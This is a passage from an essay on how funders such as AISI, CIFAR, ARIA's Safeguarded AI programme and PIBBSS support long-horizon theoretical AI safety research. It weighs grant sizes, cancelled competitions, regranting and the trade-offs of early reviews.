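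Individual awards in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, the smallest award pays one person for six months and the largest pays five people for two years. A theory that needs ten years would therefore have to win support several times. AISI also offers computing power, introductions to private investors, and discussions with one of its own researchers. These discussions are an inexpensive version of the detailed feedback that Howard Hughes scientists receive.

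Winners agree an execution plan in advance, so the simplest sign of failure is not carrying it out. That could be unfair to a theorist who discovers in the third month that the original question was the wrong one. AISI could count a well-argued change of question as a result, especially since its own researchers will often be close enough to the work to judge the change.

CIFAR once supported neural network researchers for years without asking for a product, but its separate safety programme is much less theoretical. The Canadian government gave CIFAR 27 million Canadian dollars for AI safety. In its first year, the programme spent 2.4 million on 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). One helps civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and another studies the risks of companion chatbots. These may be good projects, but a funder that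 was patient in the past won't necessarily be patient in its next programme. CIFAR also takes part in the Alignment Project, through which four Canadian researchers have won support, according to Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) hired David Dalrymple, who had an ambitious plan, as a programme director. It funded the parts of his plan through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, instead of asking many researchers for ideas.

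He wanted to get useful work from powerful AI without having to trust it. Engineers might write a mathematical model of an electricity grid and a precise requirement, such as a yearly chance of blackout below one in 10,000. An AI system would then design a controller and prove that it met the requirement in the model. A much simpler program would check the proof. The guarantee would be only as good as the model, so if the engineers left out cyberattacks, the proof wouldn't cover them.

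ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first was the mathematical language and software for writing such models and checking proofs. The second was the machine learning that would make AI systems good at using them. The third was trials in particular industries.

ARIA planned to choose a single team for the main stage of the machine learning work. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants would propose technical milestones, agree the final version with ARIA, and send brief progress reports every quarter. This arrangement is closer to an engineering contract than to a Howard Hughes appointment, since the milestones would specify what the team should have built by a given date.

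ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview ARIA (2025) published that November, Dalrymple said he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no team. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him than when the programme began, because the last four or five leading models had led him to expect many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?"

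By ARIA's own standard, this was a good reason to stop. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann explains that an ARIA programme should aim for something unlikely to happen without ARIA. If the abilities were coming anyway, the £18 million would have made little difference, even if the team had met every milestone. Recent progress in machine-written proofs suggests that Dalrymple was at least partly right.

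ARIA stopped before making the award, so no team lost money it was already spending, but applicants had spent time on proposals. ARIA benefits from being able to change course, but this flexibility makes things harder for the people it wants to attract. A researcher thinking of leaving a secure job for a programme like this would also have to consider how quickly the funder might change its mind.

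ARIA moved its efforts to the first technical area, the mathematical tools, and widened its ambitions there. Nora Ammann, co-founder of PIBBSS, has since replaced Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a further shift "toward application", probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. This could be another example of drift toward nearer-term work, or it could be what a successful foundational programme does once its tools are ready for use. Whether ARIA keeps paying for the underlying mathematics would be better evidence of which it is than the change of emphasis.

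### Small grants and PIBBSS

A regranting scheme gives individuals a budget and lets them choose grants on their own judgement. It helps odd ideas mainly because an applicant needs only one person to say yes. Suppose each regrantor has a 20% chance of seeing the value of a good but strange proposal. If ten of them judge it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 89%. Bad proposals benefit too. If each regrantor has a 5% chance of mistakenly funding a bad proposal, the chance that at least one does is 40%.

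The advantage disappears if everyone defers to the same experts. Ryan Kidd, who gave PIBBSS $25,000 through the regranting site Manifund, wanted PIBBSS to supply the expertise he lacked. He gave only the project's minimum so that other donors would have time to consider it. A grant of that size can't pay for a long project.

PIBBSS therefore does much of the judging. For its summer fellowship, people who know the programme read CVs and letters, then set applicants work trials that include a research proposal. Applicants are then interviewed and matched with mentors. In 2024, PIBBSS selected affiliates, who get longer support, based on a strong research record and word-of-mouth recommendations, with very limited public rounds. Teixeira, its research director, said in the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the affiliate route carried less risk and was closer to his taste.

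Kidd urged PIBBSS to publish its selection methods and ask for criticism. The researcher who led that year's fellowship agreed that it didn't do this well, but wanted critics from outside AI safety involved too. A mentor added that programmes that admit only the highest scorers on a single measure tend to get similar people. PIBBSS could take someone with an unusual background whom MATS would reject, even for research on a mainstream subject such as interpretability.

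Ammann described the purpose of this support using "idea readiness levels", adapted from the scale engineers use for new technology. An idea at levels 1 to 3 is still vague. By levels 5 to 7, it has some evidence that outsiders can understand, and other funders can take over. She thought few places helped people get from the first stage to the second. She considered Shai's work a good example of such help, though his ideas were already fairly mature when he arrived.

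On this view, a theory fails if its supporters never find a way to connect it with a real system, but it hasn't failed just because it can't make a prediction yet. That leaves open how many years a funder should support them.

### When should a theory meet a real system?

Teixeira favors early experiments, but he considers current deep learning systems imperfect stand-ins for the AI people fear, and warns that researchers who forget this will make mistakes. He doesn't object to philosophy, but he rejects the idea that, because the dangerous systems don't exist yet, people need to spend a long time on it before doing any experiments. After MIRI turned to policy, he also saw a case for PIBBSS to host theory that didn't fit his preference for quick experiments.

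Adam Scholl worried that the founders of new sciences often learned from the world in ways their contemporaries couldn't recognise. Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, published in 1824, gives both men some support. Carnot started from steam engines, which were common by then, but he analysed an ideal engine that nobody could build. Few people noticed the theory until Émile Clapeyron reworked it ten years later. Carnot could easily have told a funder which real machines his theory was about, but he would probably have lost his grant if the funder had wanted a better engine within two years.

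A funder can require researchers to test their theories against real systems without requiring fast results. This is fairly easy for theories of learning, since small networks are cheap to train. It is harder for agent theorists such as Alex Altair, who study machines far more powerful than any that exist, but they could at least say what observation would make them doubt that their idealised agent resembles a real one.

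An early review saves money only if it can recognise promising work. Imagine 100 projects that each cost £100,000 a year for six years, and that five of them will eventually succeed. Funding them all to the end costs £60 million, or £12 million per success. Now suppose the funder reviews them after two years and always lets 40% of the eventual failures continue:

| Eventual successes that pass the review | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
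|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £60 million | 5 | £12 million |
| 80% | £36.8 million | 4 | £9.2 million |
| 61% | £36.4 million | 3 | £12 million |
| 30% | £35.8 million | 1.5 | £24 million |

A review that passes 80% of the eventual successes is clearly worthwhile. If reviewers mistake early polish for promise and pass only 30% of them, each success costs twice as much as it would with no review. The funder breaks even at about 61%. Funders of theory rarely know what share of eventual successes their reviews pass, because they seldom follow the projects they dropped.

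One commenter in the PIBBSS discussion doubted that funders should pay now for theory that is far from producing results, since they could start funding it if governments paused AI development and there was more time. Kidd had suggested that agent foundations would be useful in a pause because researchers could use it to check alignment work done by AI. The commenter found this the most persuasive argument for the field but still hesitated, because nobody knows how quickly people would lose the ability to follow the AI's work.

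Waiting to fund proofs is more reasonable than waiting to develop researchers. Kidd thinks it often takes years to develop someone who can connect theory with experiments, and a pause might not last that long. Keeping 20 such people employed at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025.
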